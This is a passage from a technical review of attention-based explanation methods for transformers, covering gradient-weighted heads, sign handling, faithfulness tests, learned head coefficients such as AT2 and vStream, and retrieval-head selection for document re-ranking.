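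Chefer and colleagues combine the layers much as rollout does. For an image classifier, they removed patches from most to least important and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.3, rollout 20.1 and the last layer's attention 24.0. When they removed the least important patches first, where higher is better, their method scored 54.6 and rollout 53.1. Explaining the target class instead of the predicted one improved their method's scores to 16.7 and 55.7, which suggests that the maps depend on the class.

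Setting negative contributions to zero removes evidence against the answer. If both heads in the opening example pushed the output down, "good" would score zero, the same as a word the model had ignored. If they pushed equally hard in opposite directions, only the positive head would count, so the word would get a positive score despite having no net effect.

### Weighting whole heads by their gradients

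Chefer and colleagues correct every entry of every attention matrix. One can instead leave each head's pattern intact and change how much the head counts. Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, do this for image classifiers in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the attention in each head.
2. Summarise each head's gradients $G^h$ in one number, either the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). Divide by the total over heads, so that the head weights sum to 1.
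3. Multiply each head's attention matrix by its weight, then combine the layers with a version of rollout.

They tested the method on one large image transformer, trained further on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The comparison includes Grad-CAM, an older method that uses gradients to find the regions that favour a class:

| | Grad-CAM | Rollout | GMAR, L1 | GMAR, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
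| Average drop (lower is better) | 22.61 | 25.78 | 23.93 | **22.13** |
| Average increase (higher is better) | **65.8** | 46.2 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 10.75 | 11.97 | 12.15 | **12.16** |
| Deletion (lower is better) | **10.09** | 12.17 | 10.62 | 10.64 |

Average drop is the average percentage fall in the model's confidence when its input is only what the map highlights. Average increase is the percentage of images for which its confidence rises instead.

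Both versions of GMAR beat rollout on all four measures, but the gain on insertion is tiny, and Grad-CAM remains ahead on two of them. Jo and colleagues report no margins of error. Their formula treats the residual connection differently from ordinary rollout, because it adds the identity matrix after multiplying by each layer's attention. With two layers, this leaves out the route that goes through attention in the first layer and bypasses it in the second. Some of the difference from rollout may therefore not come from the head weights.

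The larger problem is that both norms discard the gradient's sign. A head that strongly opposes the predicted class has large gradients, so GMAR gives it a large weight and adds its attention to the map as if it were support. Gradients can also be large where the head hardly attends. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) reduces this problem by weighting gradient size by the head's attention, and it sets the weakest heads in each layer to zero. *GLIMPSE* (2025) combines the two approaches, keeping the positive part of gradient times attention within each head and giving more weight to heads with more positive support.

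### Keeping the sign

The differences between these rules are easiest to see in the opening example. The table gives the score of "good" when both heads attend to it with a weight of 0.8, and treats the output as a single number:

| Rule | Pushes of +1 and +1 | Pushes of +1 and −1 | Pushes of −1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean of the vectors' lengths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
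| Length of the mean vector | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean positive part of gradient × attention | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention weighted by the size of each head's gradients | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean of gradient × attention, with signs | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Weighting heads by the size of their gradients makes no difference here, because the two heads have gradients of the same size. Only the last rule gives the net effect in every case. But it gives zero both to a word for which the heads' positive and negative contributions cancel and to a word that neither head attends to. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would distinguish the two cases.

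Keeping the sign can also make a map harder to read. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) compared three versions of Chefer and colleagues' method on an image classifier, using only positive gradients, absolute values or the full gradient. Absolute values highlighted every object the model recognised, regardless of the class being explained. On pictures of two animals, the full gradient marked one animal as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it, with less background noise than the positive-only version.

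The full gradient worked poorly on pictures of a single object. Cui and colleagues suggest that all 1,000 classes then depend on the same region, leaving no separate region for the opposing evidence. They got clearer maps by introducing a second class. Their evidence is mainly example images, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

Signed scores also need a suitable scale. *TPA* (2025) points out that the outputs of heads add up exactly, but the changes in probability that they cause don't, because the softmax is not linear. Suppose the model is choosing between two words and the first leads by 2 logits, so its probability is 0.88. A head that adds 1 to the lead raises the probability to 0.95, and a head that subtracts 1 lowers it to 0.73. The changes of +0.07 and −0.15 wrongly suggest a net loss, when the two effects cancel in logits.

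*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) gives each head a signed score in a classifier with two classes, "injection" and "benign". A positive score means the head pushes the classifier towards "injection", and the size of the score gives the strength of the push. A few heads dominate. The scores show which heads disagree, which a single attention map can't do, but they don't by themselves locate the words behind the disagreement.

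### How often attention gets the direction wrong

Losing the sign would matter little if heads and tokens rarely opposed the final answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often losing the sign leads to errors. For each input, they removed the token or image region with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction moved in the direction the score implied. An explanation fails the test if, for example, removing a region with a high positive score makes the model more confident. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the region, since any one way may produce an unnatural input.

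These are the shares of inputs that failed, on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about pictures (VQA 2.0):

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The item with the most attention counted against the prediction in more than a quarter of cases. Multiplying attention by the full gradient removed most of these errors. Using only the gradient's sign or only its absolute value also helped, even though the absolute value has no sign. The absolute value probably helps because it changes which item ranks first, and the new top item more often supports the prediction.

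The usual tests of faithfulness missed these failures. For one transformer, explanations with these failures had nearly the same sufficiency scores as explanations without them. Sufficiency and similar measures depend on many tokens at once, so an error about the top token has little effect on them. Small differences in those measures, such as those between GMAR and rollout, are therefore little evidence of whether a map gets the direction right.

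The test checks only one item per input, and it judges attention weights on whether they mark opposition, which they have no way to do. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and those for the two text tasks were recurrent or convolutional networks with added attention, so the percentages can't be carried over to current language models. As Liu and colleagues added layers, failures became more common for nearly all methods, including those that use gradients.

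### The case against gradients

That last finding supports an old objection, that gradients are local and noisy. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while an explanation usually concerns the effect of whether a token is present. Suppose two heads each add 1 to an answer's score, but a later layer caps their total at 1. A small change to either head's attention has no effect, so both gradients are zero, and so is any importance measure that multiplies by them, even though removing both heads would remove their entire contribution.

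Methods without gradients can also do better. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* scores each token by how close its transformed vector lies to the output of the attention block, then multiplies the layers together as rollout does. On long film reviews, removing the words this method ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.21 for the best of five gradient methods and 0.09 for rollout. It was the most faithful method on three BERT-type models, and it uses no information about the class.

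This is good evidence against trusting gradients automatically, but it doesn't show that they are a bad way to weight heads. The five methods used gradients with respect to the input words, and none multiplied gradients by attention, the method that made the fewest errors of direction in Liu and colleagues' tests. Gradients seem useful for estimating the direction of a head's effect, and removing a few of the highest-scoring heads or tokens is a sensible check on the estimate. Researchers can also fit each head's weight to the results of such ablations without using gradients.

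A different objection is that weighting by class changes the question, since someone may want to know what the model attended to regardless of its prediction. In the iPhone prompt, heads that support "Apple" and heads that oppose it both attend to the word "Google", and a plain average of their attention shows this correctly. Weighting those heads by their support for "Apple" would show less about where they attend. Cui and colleagues' maps with absolute gradients are similarly useful because they show everything the classifier recognised.

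For this question, attention scaled by the value vector is usually a better choice than a gradient. It discounts tokens that attract attention but contribute little, such as BERT's separator, without favouring any answer, but it can't explain why the model chose "Google".

Telling whether a head supports or opposes a prediction requires signed contributions and a choice of what to compare. A head that raises the logits of "Google" and "Apple" by 1 each supports "Google" if we look at that word alone, but has no effect on which of the two scores higher. Ortu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each head on the difference between the two logits. For a classifier with many classes, the explainer has to choose which rival class's logit to subtract, and a head can support the prediction against one rival while opposing it against another.

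## Can the weight given to each head be learned?

Masking parts of an input shows which parts matter, but repeating the experiment for every explanation is slow. A faster approach is to run many such ablations once, find which heads' attention predicts the results, and rely on those heads for later explanations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does this with a method called Attribution with Attention, or AT2, which learns one coefficient per head to set how much that head's attention counts.

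### How AT2 works

AT2 explains a piece of text that a language model has written, usually one sentence. It gives a score to each *source*, which can be a token, sentence or passage in the prompt, or a part of the model's own written reasoning. For each head $h$ and source $s$, it adds up the attention to the source's tokens and averages the total over the tokens of the explained text $Y$:

$$x_s^h=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j\in Y}\sum_{t\in s}A^h_{jt}$$

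The source's score is a weighted sum over every head in every layer, where $\theta_h$ is the coefficient of head $h$:

$$\tau_s=\sum_h \theta_h\,x_s^h$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, that means 1,024 coefficients. AT2 learns them in four steps:

1. Take a training example and mask each source with a probability of one half, so that no head can attend to it. Repeat this with different random masks.
2. For each mask, record the probability $p$ that the model still gives to its original text, and convert it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
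3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the results, on average over the training examples.

After training, explaining a new text takes only its attention weights and the stored coefficients.

Averaging the heads is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal. Their shared value can be any positive number without changing the ranking of the sources or the correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues start training from equal coefficients, so AT2 begins as the average and moves away from it only where that improves the predictions.

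Suppose a prompt has three sentences, which give a museum's opening time, address and ticket price, and the model has correctly stated the opening time. One head gives the three sentences attention of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and a second gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The rest of their attention goes elsewhere. These invented results come from masking one sentence at a time:

| Sentence masked | Actual log-odds | Prediction, both coefficients 0.5 | Prediction, coefficients 1 and 0 |
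|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Opening time | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Address | 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ticket price | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

With equal coefficients, the opening time and the ticket price get the same score, and the predictions correlate with the results at 0.52. Using only the first head raises the correlation to 0.99. Giving the second head a coefficient of −0.17 raises it to almost exactly 1, because this cancels the small score the first head gives the ticket price.

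### Two measures of success

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the log-probability of the original text when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are masked:

$$\ln p(Y\mid\text{all sources})-\ln p(Y\mid\text{top } k \text{ masked})$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the log probability drops by ln 4, or about 1.39. A method can do well on this measure by finding the few most important sources, even if it ranks the others badly.

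The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, covers all the sources. For each of many random masks, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources to predict the model's probability. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, so 1 means that the predictions put all the masks in the right order.

AT2 has an advantage on the LDS because its training maximises a similar correlation under the same kind of random masking. Testing on new examples rules out memorisation, but it doesn't remove this advantage over average attention, which isn't trained for that objective. The top-k drop is a little more independent of AT2's training, though it also relies on masking.

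As *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains, both measures concern contributions to the model's original response. Readers may expect something different from a citation. If a model can name the capital of France without the context, masking the sentence that states the capital may not change the response. That sentence should then score low on both measures, even though it supports the answer.

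### Average attention against learned coefficients

For each set of coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each. They then tested on 400 new examples per dataset, explained each sentence of a response separately, and measured the LDS and the top-5 drop. They covered two tasks:

| | Explaining answers by the supplied text | Explaining answers by the model's written reasoning |
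|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B |
| Test datasets | CNN DailyMail (news summaries); HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO (questions about texts) | DROP (reasoning about a paragraph); Global Opinions QA (opinions on world issues) |
| General training data | Dolly 15k (varied instructions) | AGIEval (law, logic and mathematics problems) |

The most demanding comparison was with a separate linear model for each response, fitted to 32 to 256 ablations of that response. This method follows *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) and learns a score for each source directly, without using attention.

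AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradient size, and did about as well as the separate linear models with a substantial number of ablations. On Phi-3.5-mini, average attention did quite poorly, but AT2 still matched the linear models, which require more computation.

Comparing average attention with AT2 isolates the effect of how heads are combined, because the two methods use the same attention weights, add them up over the same tokens, treat the layers in the same way and differ only in their coefficients. On Phi-3.5-mini, the attention weights therefore contained useful information about which sources mattered, and averaging obscured it. A poor result for averaged attention doesn't show that attention weights are uninformative, a possibility that earlier comparisons with a single rule left open.

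The learned coefficients suggest one reason for the trouble with Phi-3.5-mini. Its largest coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so an average over all layers includes many heads that add little to the prediction. In the other two models, the large coefficients are spread more evenly across layers.

AT2 can match a method that runs new ablations for every response, partly because it pools measurements across prompts. A prompt from Natural Questions can have 20,000 characters, usually several thousand tokens, so even 256 ablations provide far fewer measurements than there are tokens to score. The per-response method therefore relies on the assumption that most sources have no effect. AT2 has 64,000 measurements for learning roughly a thousand coefficients, but it relies on the assumption that a given head is equally informative for every prompt.

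### The field-goal example

One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples uses a report of an American football game between the Chargers and the Texans. The question is how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. Phi-3.5-mini correctly answers 21 yards, then adds in a second sentence that he made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The explanation is for the second sentence.

The report contains many other distances, such as 55-yard and 12-yard touchdown passes. Head 4 in layer 19 attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25". Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 attend to other parts of the report that seem unrelated to the sentence. Averaging all the heads gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

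AT2, trained only on the general Dolly data, gives high scores to tokens related to Rackers' field goals. The head with the largest coefficient attends to clearly relevant tokens, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attends to apparently unrelated ones. The scores also resemble those from 256 ablations specific to this response, which don't use attention. This is better evidence than the highlighted tokens, because we judge the relevance of a highlighted number partly by how plausible it looks.

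The two methods can disagree on a single text. In another example, Phi-3.5-mini had to decide which of two magazines closed first, and gave an answer that contradicted its own dates. AT2 highlighted one short phrase about one of the magazines, while the 256 ablations pointed to dozens of fragments across the prompt. Either AT2 missed something or 256 ablations were too few to separate real effects from noise. A user can't decide which explanation to trust here from the methods' similar average scores.

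### Transfer, cost and pruning

AT2 performed similarly whether its training examples came from the test task or from the general dataset. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked well when the sources were whole sentences. This makes it practical to train the coefficients once per model and share them. Cohen-Wang's software package *AT2* offers trained coefficients for several models, including Phi-4-mini.

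Training AT2 takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. AT2 therefore uses less total compute than running 32 ablations per response after roughly 2,000 responses, or than running 256 ablations per response after about 250.

Fast implementations of attention often don't store the weights, so AT2 may have to recompute them. Even with recomputation, an explanation in a test with Llama 3.1 8B took less than half as long as one run of the model and less than an eighth as long as computing gradients.

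Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could improve the model's answers. Questions in HotpotQA require facts from two passages, which come mixed with several irrelevant ones. They kept only the passages with the highest scores and asked the model again. Across 4,000 questions, pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with 32 ablations per question.

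This result is a useful check because it doesn't depend on random masking. But it measures whether the scores identify passages that help answer the question, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. If an irrelevant passage misled the model in its first answer, a faithful explanation would give that passage a high score, and keeping it could mislead the model again. The researchers also trained these coefficients on HotpotQA itself, so the test provides little evidence about how well they transfer.

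### Learned weights for images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to models that reason in writing about an image. Its method, vStream, scores regions of the image for each step of the reasoning while the model is still writing. A separate vision model first groups neighbouring patches into regions, such as an object or a block of text, usually 16 to 128 per image. vStream then averages each head's attention over the region and the step, and learns one weight for every head in every layer from 32 random masks per example.

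They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. Each cell gives the LDS and then the top-5 drop, averaged over the five subjects:

| Method | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.1V | MiMo-VL | Cosmos-Reason1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.15 |
| Average attention | 0.40 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
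| AttnLRP | 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| TAM | 0.69 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.96 |
| vStream | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 1.02 | 0.70 / 1.00 |

A drop of 1.00 means that masking the top five regions reduces the probability of the model's text to 37% of its original value. For average attention on Qwen3-VL, the drop is 0.29, which reduces the probability to 75% of its original value.

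Random scores have an LDS of about 0.3 rather than zero. This is probably because the scores are all positive, so both their sum and the likelihood of the model's original text tend to be higher when more of the image is visible. The LDS of average attention is therefore only about 0.1 better than chance. Attention rollout hardly improves on average attention, with a mean LDS of 0.41 over the four models.

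The learned weights may not account for all of the large gap between average attention and vStream. The average-attention baseline sums the attention within each region, which favours large regions, while vStream takes the mean.

TAM also comes close to vStream without learning any weights. Kang and colleagues describe TAM as multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector and usually giving later layers more weight. This suggests that correcting attention for what the heads pass on could bring much of the benefit of learning weights. The advantage of vStream is speed. On Qwen3-VL, it took 0.024 seconds for ten tokens, compared with 1.9 seconds for TAM and 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP, which traces importance backwards through the network.

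The weights transferred less well between subjects than AT2's results on text might suggest. For Qwen3-VL, weights trained on mathematics had an LDS of 0.72 on new mathematics problems. Weights trained on documents had an LDS of 0.53 on mathematics, which is still better than the 0.39 for average attention. Training on a mixture of subjects removed the problem. Weights trained on natural images also did well on medical scans, with an LDS of 0.67 compared with 0.41 for average attention.

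The paper is less clear about which heads the weights apply to. The main description of the method uses every layer, but one appendix mentions only the last layer and another prioritizes layers 11 to 20. The paper's maps of the learned weights show the largest weights in the early and middle layers of all four models.

### One coefficient for every input

A learned explanation still depends on the input, because the attention weights do, but its coefficients are the same for every input. Suppose a head's attention to dates is a good guide when the question asks for a date, and irrelevant otherwise. A single coefficient fitted to both cases will be too low for questions that ask for a date and too high for the rest. Gradient-based head weights can change with each input, as can the heads chosen by methods that select them for each query.

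The learned weights depend on the training examples. Kang and colleagues trained vStream only on problems that the model had answered correctly. When the model was reasoning towards a wrong answer, vStream's predictions became less accurate after about a fifth of the reasoning. The explanations may therefore be least reliable when someone is trying to find out why the model made a mistake.

### Effects that don't add up

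AT2 also assumes that the effects of sources add up. Imagine a prompt in which two sentences state the same fact, and another in which the model has to combine two sentences to reach the answer. With invented log-odds, the four possible masks give:

| Sentences visible | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only the first | 3 | −1 |
| Only the second | 3 | −1 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 |

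A linear model fitted to all four results gives each sentence a score of 2 in both cases. This is better than masking one sentence at a time, which would make both duplicate sentences seem unimportant. But a reader can't tell from the scores whether one sentence would have been enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights miss such interactions, which may also limit vStream. Masking regions and measuring the effects directly gave an average LDS of 0.72, only slightly above vStream's 0.70, and took about 70 times as long. If those measurements covered one region at a time, most of vStream's remaining error would come from adding up the effects, not from the head weights.

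A more complex way to combine the heads made little difference. When Kang and colleagues replaced the 1,152 weights for Qwen3-VL with a small neural network of 295,424 parameters, the explained share of variation in the masking effects rose from 65% to 67%. Their published algorithm still adds up the scores of separate regions, so this comparison doesn't test whether modelling interactions between regions would help.

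### Texts with half the words missing

Random masking produces inputs that a model rarely sees in normal use. When the sources are single tokens, each mask removes about half of them, and a ten-token sentence stays intact in only one of 1,024 masks on average. A mask might remove "21" from the field-goal report but keep "yard". A fall in probability may then partly reflect the model's difficulty with broken text, not only the loss of the information in the masked tokens.

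Neither the LDS nor the top-k drop can detect this problem, because both also mask tokens. AT2's good results with sentences as sources and in the pruning test are reassuring, because masking whole sentences or passages leaves more natural text. Someone who wants to use AT2's token scores could replace a few important words with plausible alternatives and check whether the model's answer changes as the scores predict.

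### What a coefficient doesn't reveal

A large AT2 coefficient shows that a head's attention helps predict the effects of masking sources. It doesn't show that the head is important to the model, because AT2 masks only sources and never removes a head. The head may attend to the right sentence while other heads extract the answer.

A head's coefficient also depends on the other heads in the sum. If two heads always have identical attention, only the total of their coefficients affects the predictions, so 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.8 and −1 would all give the same result. This improves the explanation, because duplicates don't get the extra weight they would in an average, but it makes the individual coefficients hard to interpret. Even a negative coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that a head works against the answer. In the museum example, the second head received a negative coefficient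 only because it corrected an error in the first.

Attention is also an imperfect guide to the word a model writes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". Its heads would probably attend to evidence for both words. If the model writes "cat", AT2 may also give a high score to the evidence for "dog". Changing the coefficients wouldn't reliably fix this, because the same head may attend to evidence for the chosen word in one text and for an alternative in another.

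## Do a few selected heads explain better than all of them?

AT2 keeps every head and learns a weight for each. A simpler approach gives equal weight to a few heads and ignores the rest. Researchers have compared the two options most directly in *document re-ranking*, where a fast search method finds perhaps 100 candidate documents for a query and a slower method puts them in a better order. A language model's attention can provide that better order. The model processes the candidates and the query together, and the documents that the query attends to most go to the top.

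Re-ranking is a convenient test because its datasets label which documents are relevant, so all the heads and any subset of them can be scored against the same labels. But it measures whether attention can be used to find relevant text, not whether that text caused the model's output. The model doesn't have to generate any text, since the scores come from attention it computes while processing the query.

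The usual score is nDCG@10, which covers the top ten results. With binary relevance labels, a relevant document at rank $r$ adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ to the total, which is 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a score from 0 to 1, which many papers multiply by 100.

### Ranking with every head

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, introduced *in-context re-ranking* (ICR), which uses every head. The query comes after the documents in the prompt so that, as *HeadRank* (2026) explains, the mask lets it attend to them. For each head $h$, ICR scores a document $d$ much as AT2 scores a source, but with attention from the query $Q$ instead of the model's answer:

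$$s_d^h=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in d}A^h_{ij}$$

ICR then adds up $s_d^h$ over every head in every layer, which gives the same ranking as averaging.

Some documents attract attention whatever the query is, because of their position or their punctuation. To correct for this, ICR runs the model again with "N/A" in place of the query and subtracts the second set of scores:

$$S_d=\sum_h\big(s_d^h(\text{query})-s_d^h(\text{N/A})\big)$$

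Suppose one document scores 0.30 with the real query and 0.25 with "N/A", while another scores 0.20 and 0.05. The first has the higher raw score, but the second ranks higher after the subtraction, with 0.15 against 0.05. ICR also drops tokens whose corrected scores are more than two standard deviations below the document's mean. The second run, with "N/A", adds only about 30% to the computation because the model can reuse its work on the documents.

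This *calibration* makes the scores more specific to the input by removing the attention that a document would get from an empty query. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, tested it by shuffling the candidate documents. On a set of scientific claims, Llama 3.1 8B's scores before and after a shuffle had a rank correlation of 0.25 without calibration and 0.43 with it. Calibration also raised nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.55 to 0.66. It helps a lot, but the scores still depend heavily on the order of the documents.

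Calibration can also remove the signal it is meant to isolate. In one test by Karypis and colleagues, each query comes with a long description of the user and what that user needs. The "N/A" run keeps this description, so its attention is already higher on relevant documents, and subtracting it removes some of the signal. With all of Llama's heads, calibration lowered the nDCG from 0.68 to 0.23. When they left the description out of the "N/A" run, the calibrated score rose to 0.81.

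Eight heads chosen by QRHead, a method described below, scored 0.17 on the same test with the faulty calibration and 0.91 with the corrected one. Selecting heads therefore looks harmful or helpful depending on what the calibration subtracts, and in this test the subtraction affected the score far more than the selection did.

### Choosing heads by what they copy

The idea of selecting heads for explanations goes back to *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), which looked for the heads that let a model use a fact from anywhere in a long text. It used the *needle-in-a-haystack* test, in which the experimenter hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model about it.

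Under the scoring rule in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head copies a token if the model writes that token while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the text. The head's score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies this way, averaged over many tests. The highest-scoring heads are the *retrieval heads*.

Under the rule, a head earns no credit for attending to information that the model then rephrases. If the text says a shop shuts at six and the model writes "18:00", a head that attended to "six" scores nothing.

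### Choosing heads by attention to the right document

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, replaced copying with a simpler criterion. Their method, QRHead, uses queries with known relevant documents to score each head by its average attention from the query to the relevant document $d^+$, which is $s_{d^+}^h$ in the notation above. It then ranks new documents with the top 16 heads, or 32 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and applies the same calibration as ICR.

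A high score doesn't mean that a head can tell documents apart, since it may attend even more to an irrelevant one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore compare the relevant document with a set $D^-$ of irrelevant ones. Their *contrastive retrieval heads*, or CoRe heads, are the eight with the highest average value of

$$\frac{\exp(s_{d^+}^h/\tau)}{\exp(s_{d^+}^h/\tau)+\sum_{d\in D^-}\exp(s_d^h/\tau)}$$

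where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the score reacts to differences in attention. Suppose one head gives the relevant document 0.30 and an irrelevant one 0.40, while another head gives them 0.20 and 0.05. QRHead prefers the first head because 0.30 is more than 0.20. With a temperature of 0.1, the value used for Llama, the contrastive scores are 0.27 and 0.82, so CoRe prefers the second.

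Tran and colleagues deliberately made the irrelevant documents in the selection data difficult. For each of 1,000 questions, they used 49 passages that a search model had rated as similar to the question but that didn't contain the answer.

### Choosing heads for each query

QRHead and CoRe use the same heads for every query. RouteHead, from Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, chooses them afresh each time. It learns how to do so in three steps:

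1. Rank documents with each head alone and keep the best heads, for example 64 of them.
2. For each training query, start with no heads and keep adding the one that improves the ranking most. Stop when nothing helps or the set reaches a limit such as eight heads, then try swapping heads in and out.
3. Train a small network, the router, to predict the chosen heads from the language model's internal representation of the query.

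The search in step 2 requires knowing which documents are relevant, so only the router can run on a new query. RouteHead therefore selects its heads before anyone checks the ranking. This avoids the weakness of Mylonas and colleagues' method, which searched for a rule for each text and graded the candidate rules on that same text.

### A modest and uneven advantage

Tian and colleagues compared all four methods on two benchmarks. BEIR covers a range of search tasks, such as finding medical articles or evidence for a claim, and they used 11 of its datasets. BRIGHT has harder queries about science, coding and mathematics, for which matching keywords is often not enough. These are the average nDCG@10 scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

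| Method | Heads used | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, before re-ranking | None | 38.4 | 13.7 |
| ICR | All | 48.5 | 16.2 |
| QRHead | Same few for every query | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| CoRe | Same few for every query | 47.5 | 19.5 |
| RouteHead | Chosen for each query | **50.5** | **19.8** |

Selecting heads helped on BRIGHT whichever selection rule Tian and colleagues used. On BEIR, the CoRe heads did worse than the full set of heads on eight of the 11 datasets, tied on one and did better on two. QRHead did better than the full set on nine.

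RouteHead had the best average on both benchmarks, but by only 0.5 points over QRHead on BEIR and 0.3 over CoRe on BRIGHT. The comparison gives no margins of error, so it is hard to know how much of those gaps is real. The stronger argument for RouteHead is that it does well on both benchmarks, while the better fixed set of heads differs between them. It still trailed CoRe on several coding and mathematics datasets, and Tian and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the router on ordinary web searches.

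Tran and colleagues got a different result. On 15 BEIR datasets, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2 with all heads, 51.3 with QRHead and 52.1 with CoRe. The conflict remains on the nine datasets that both papers used, where CoRe scored 0.9 points higher than the full set in Tran and colleagues' results and 0.8 lower in Tian and colleagues'. The papers also used different candidate lists. Tran and colleagues used 40 documents from a neural search model, while Tian and colleagues used 200 from a keyword search. But Tran and colleagues report that CoRe also stayed ahead with 100 candidates and with keyword search, so the cause of the conflict remains unclear.

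QRHead can also score lower than the full set. On a dataset of duplicate questions, where many wrong answers closely resemble the right one, Tran and colleagues measured 78.7 for all of Llama's heads, 74.6 for QRHead and 82.3 for CoRe. CoRe's contrastive score was designed for this situation.

Whether using fewer heads helps depends on which heads are selected. Zhang and colleagues compared four options on BEIR with the candidates in random order. With Llama 3.1 8B, 16 random heads scored 37.5, all the heads 42.8, 16 of the original retrieval heads 43.4 and 16 QRHeads 47.5. Compared with using all the heads, the random selection lowered the score by 5.3 points, slightly more than the 4.7 points gained with QRHeads.

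The gap between QRHead and the full set was 4.7 points in that test, but only 1.2 when the candidates kept their order from the keyword search. Part of the full set's usual score therefore probably comes from favouring positions that happen to hold better documents. Selected heads seem less prone to this kind of bias. Tran and colleagues found a similar pattern with document length. They used over 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. Without calibration, Llama's full set of heads scored the relevant document higher in 31% of cases, QRHead in 57% and CoRe in 58%. Calibration raised these figures to 59%, 68% and 69%.

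Attention can also identify relevant text that the model's written output does not reflect. When the same Llama model wrote out a ranking of the BEIR documents, it averaged 46.3, below ICR's 48.5. A method that ranks documents well may therefore be a poor guide to what the model would write.

### How many heads, and which ones?

Tran and colleagues added CoRe heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Accuracy peaked at four heads for Llama 3.1 8B and nine for Mistral 7B, and adding lower-ranked heads often reduced it. They saw a similar pattern on two other datasets. These results fit the idea that a few heads carry the signal and the rest dilute it.

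More heads may matter than the number at the peak. Each added head gets the same weight, so a useful but noisy head can lower the total even if a smaller weight would have improved it. A head that repeats what the first four provide adds nothing to the ranking, even if the model relies on it.

The rules choose mostly different heads. Zhang and colleagues found that the top 32 QRHeads in Llama 3.1 8B included only eight of the top 32 original retrieval heads. Tran and colleagues found that CoRe's top eight heads included three of QRHead's top eight and none of the top eight from the needle test.

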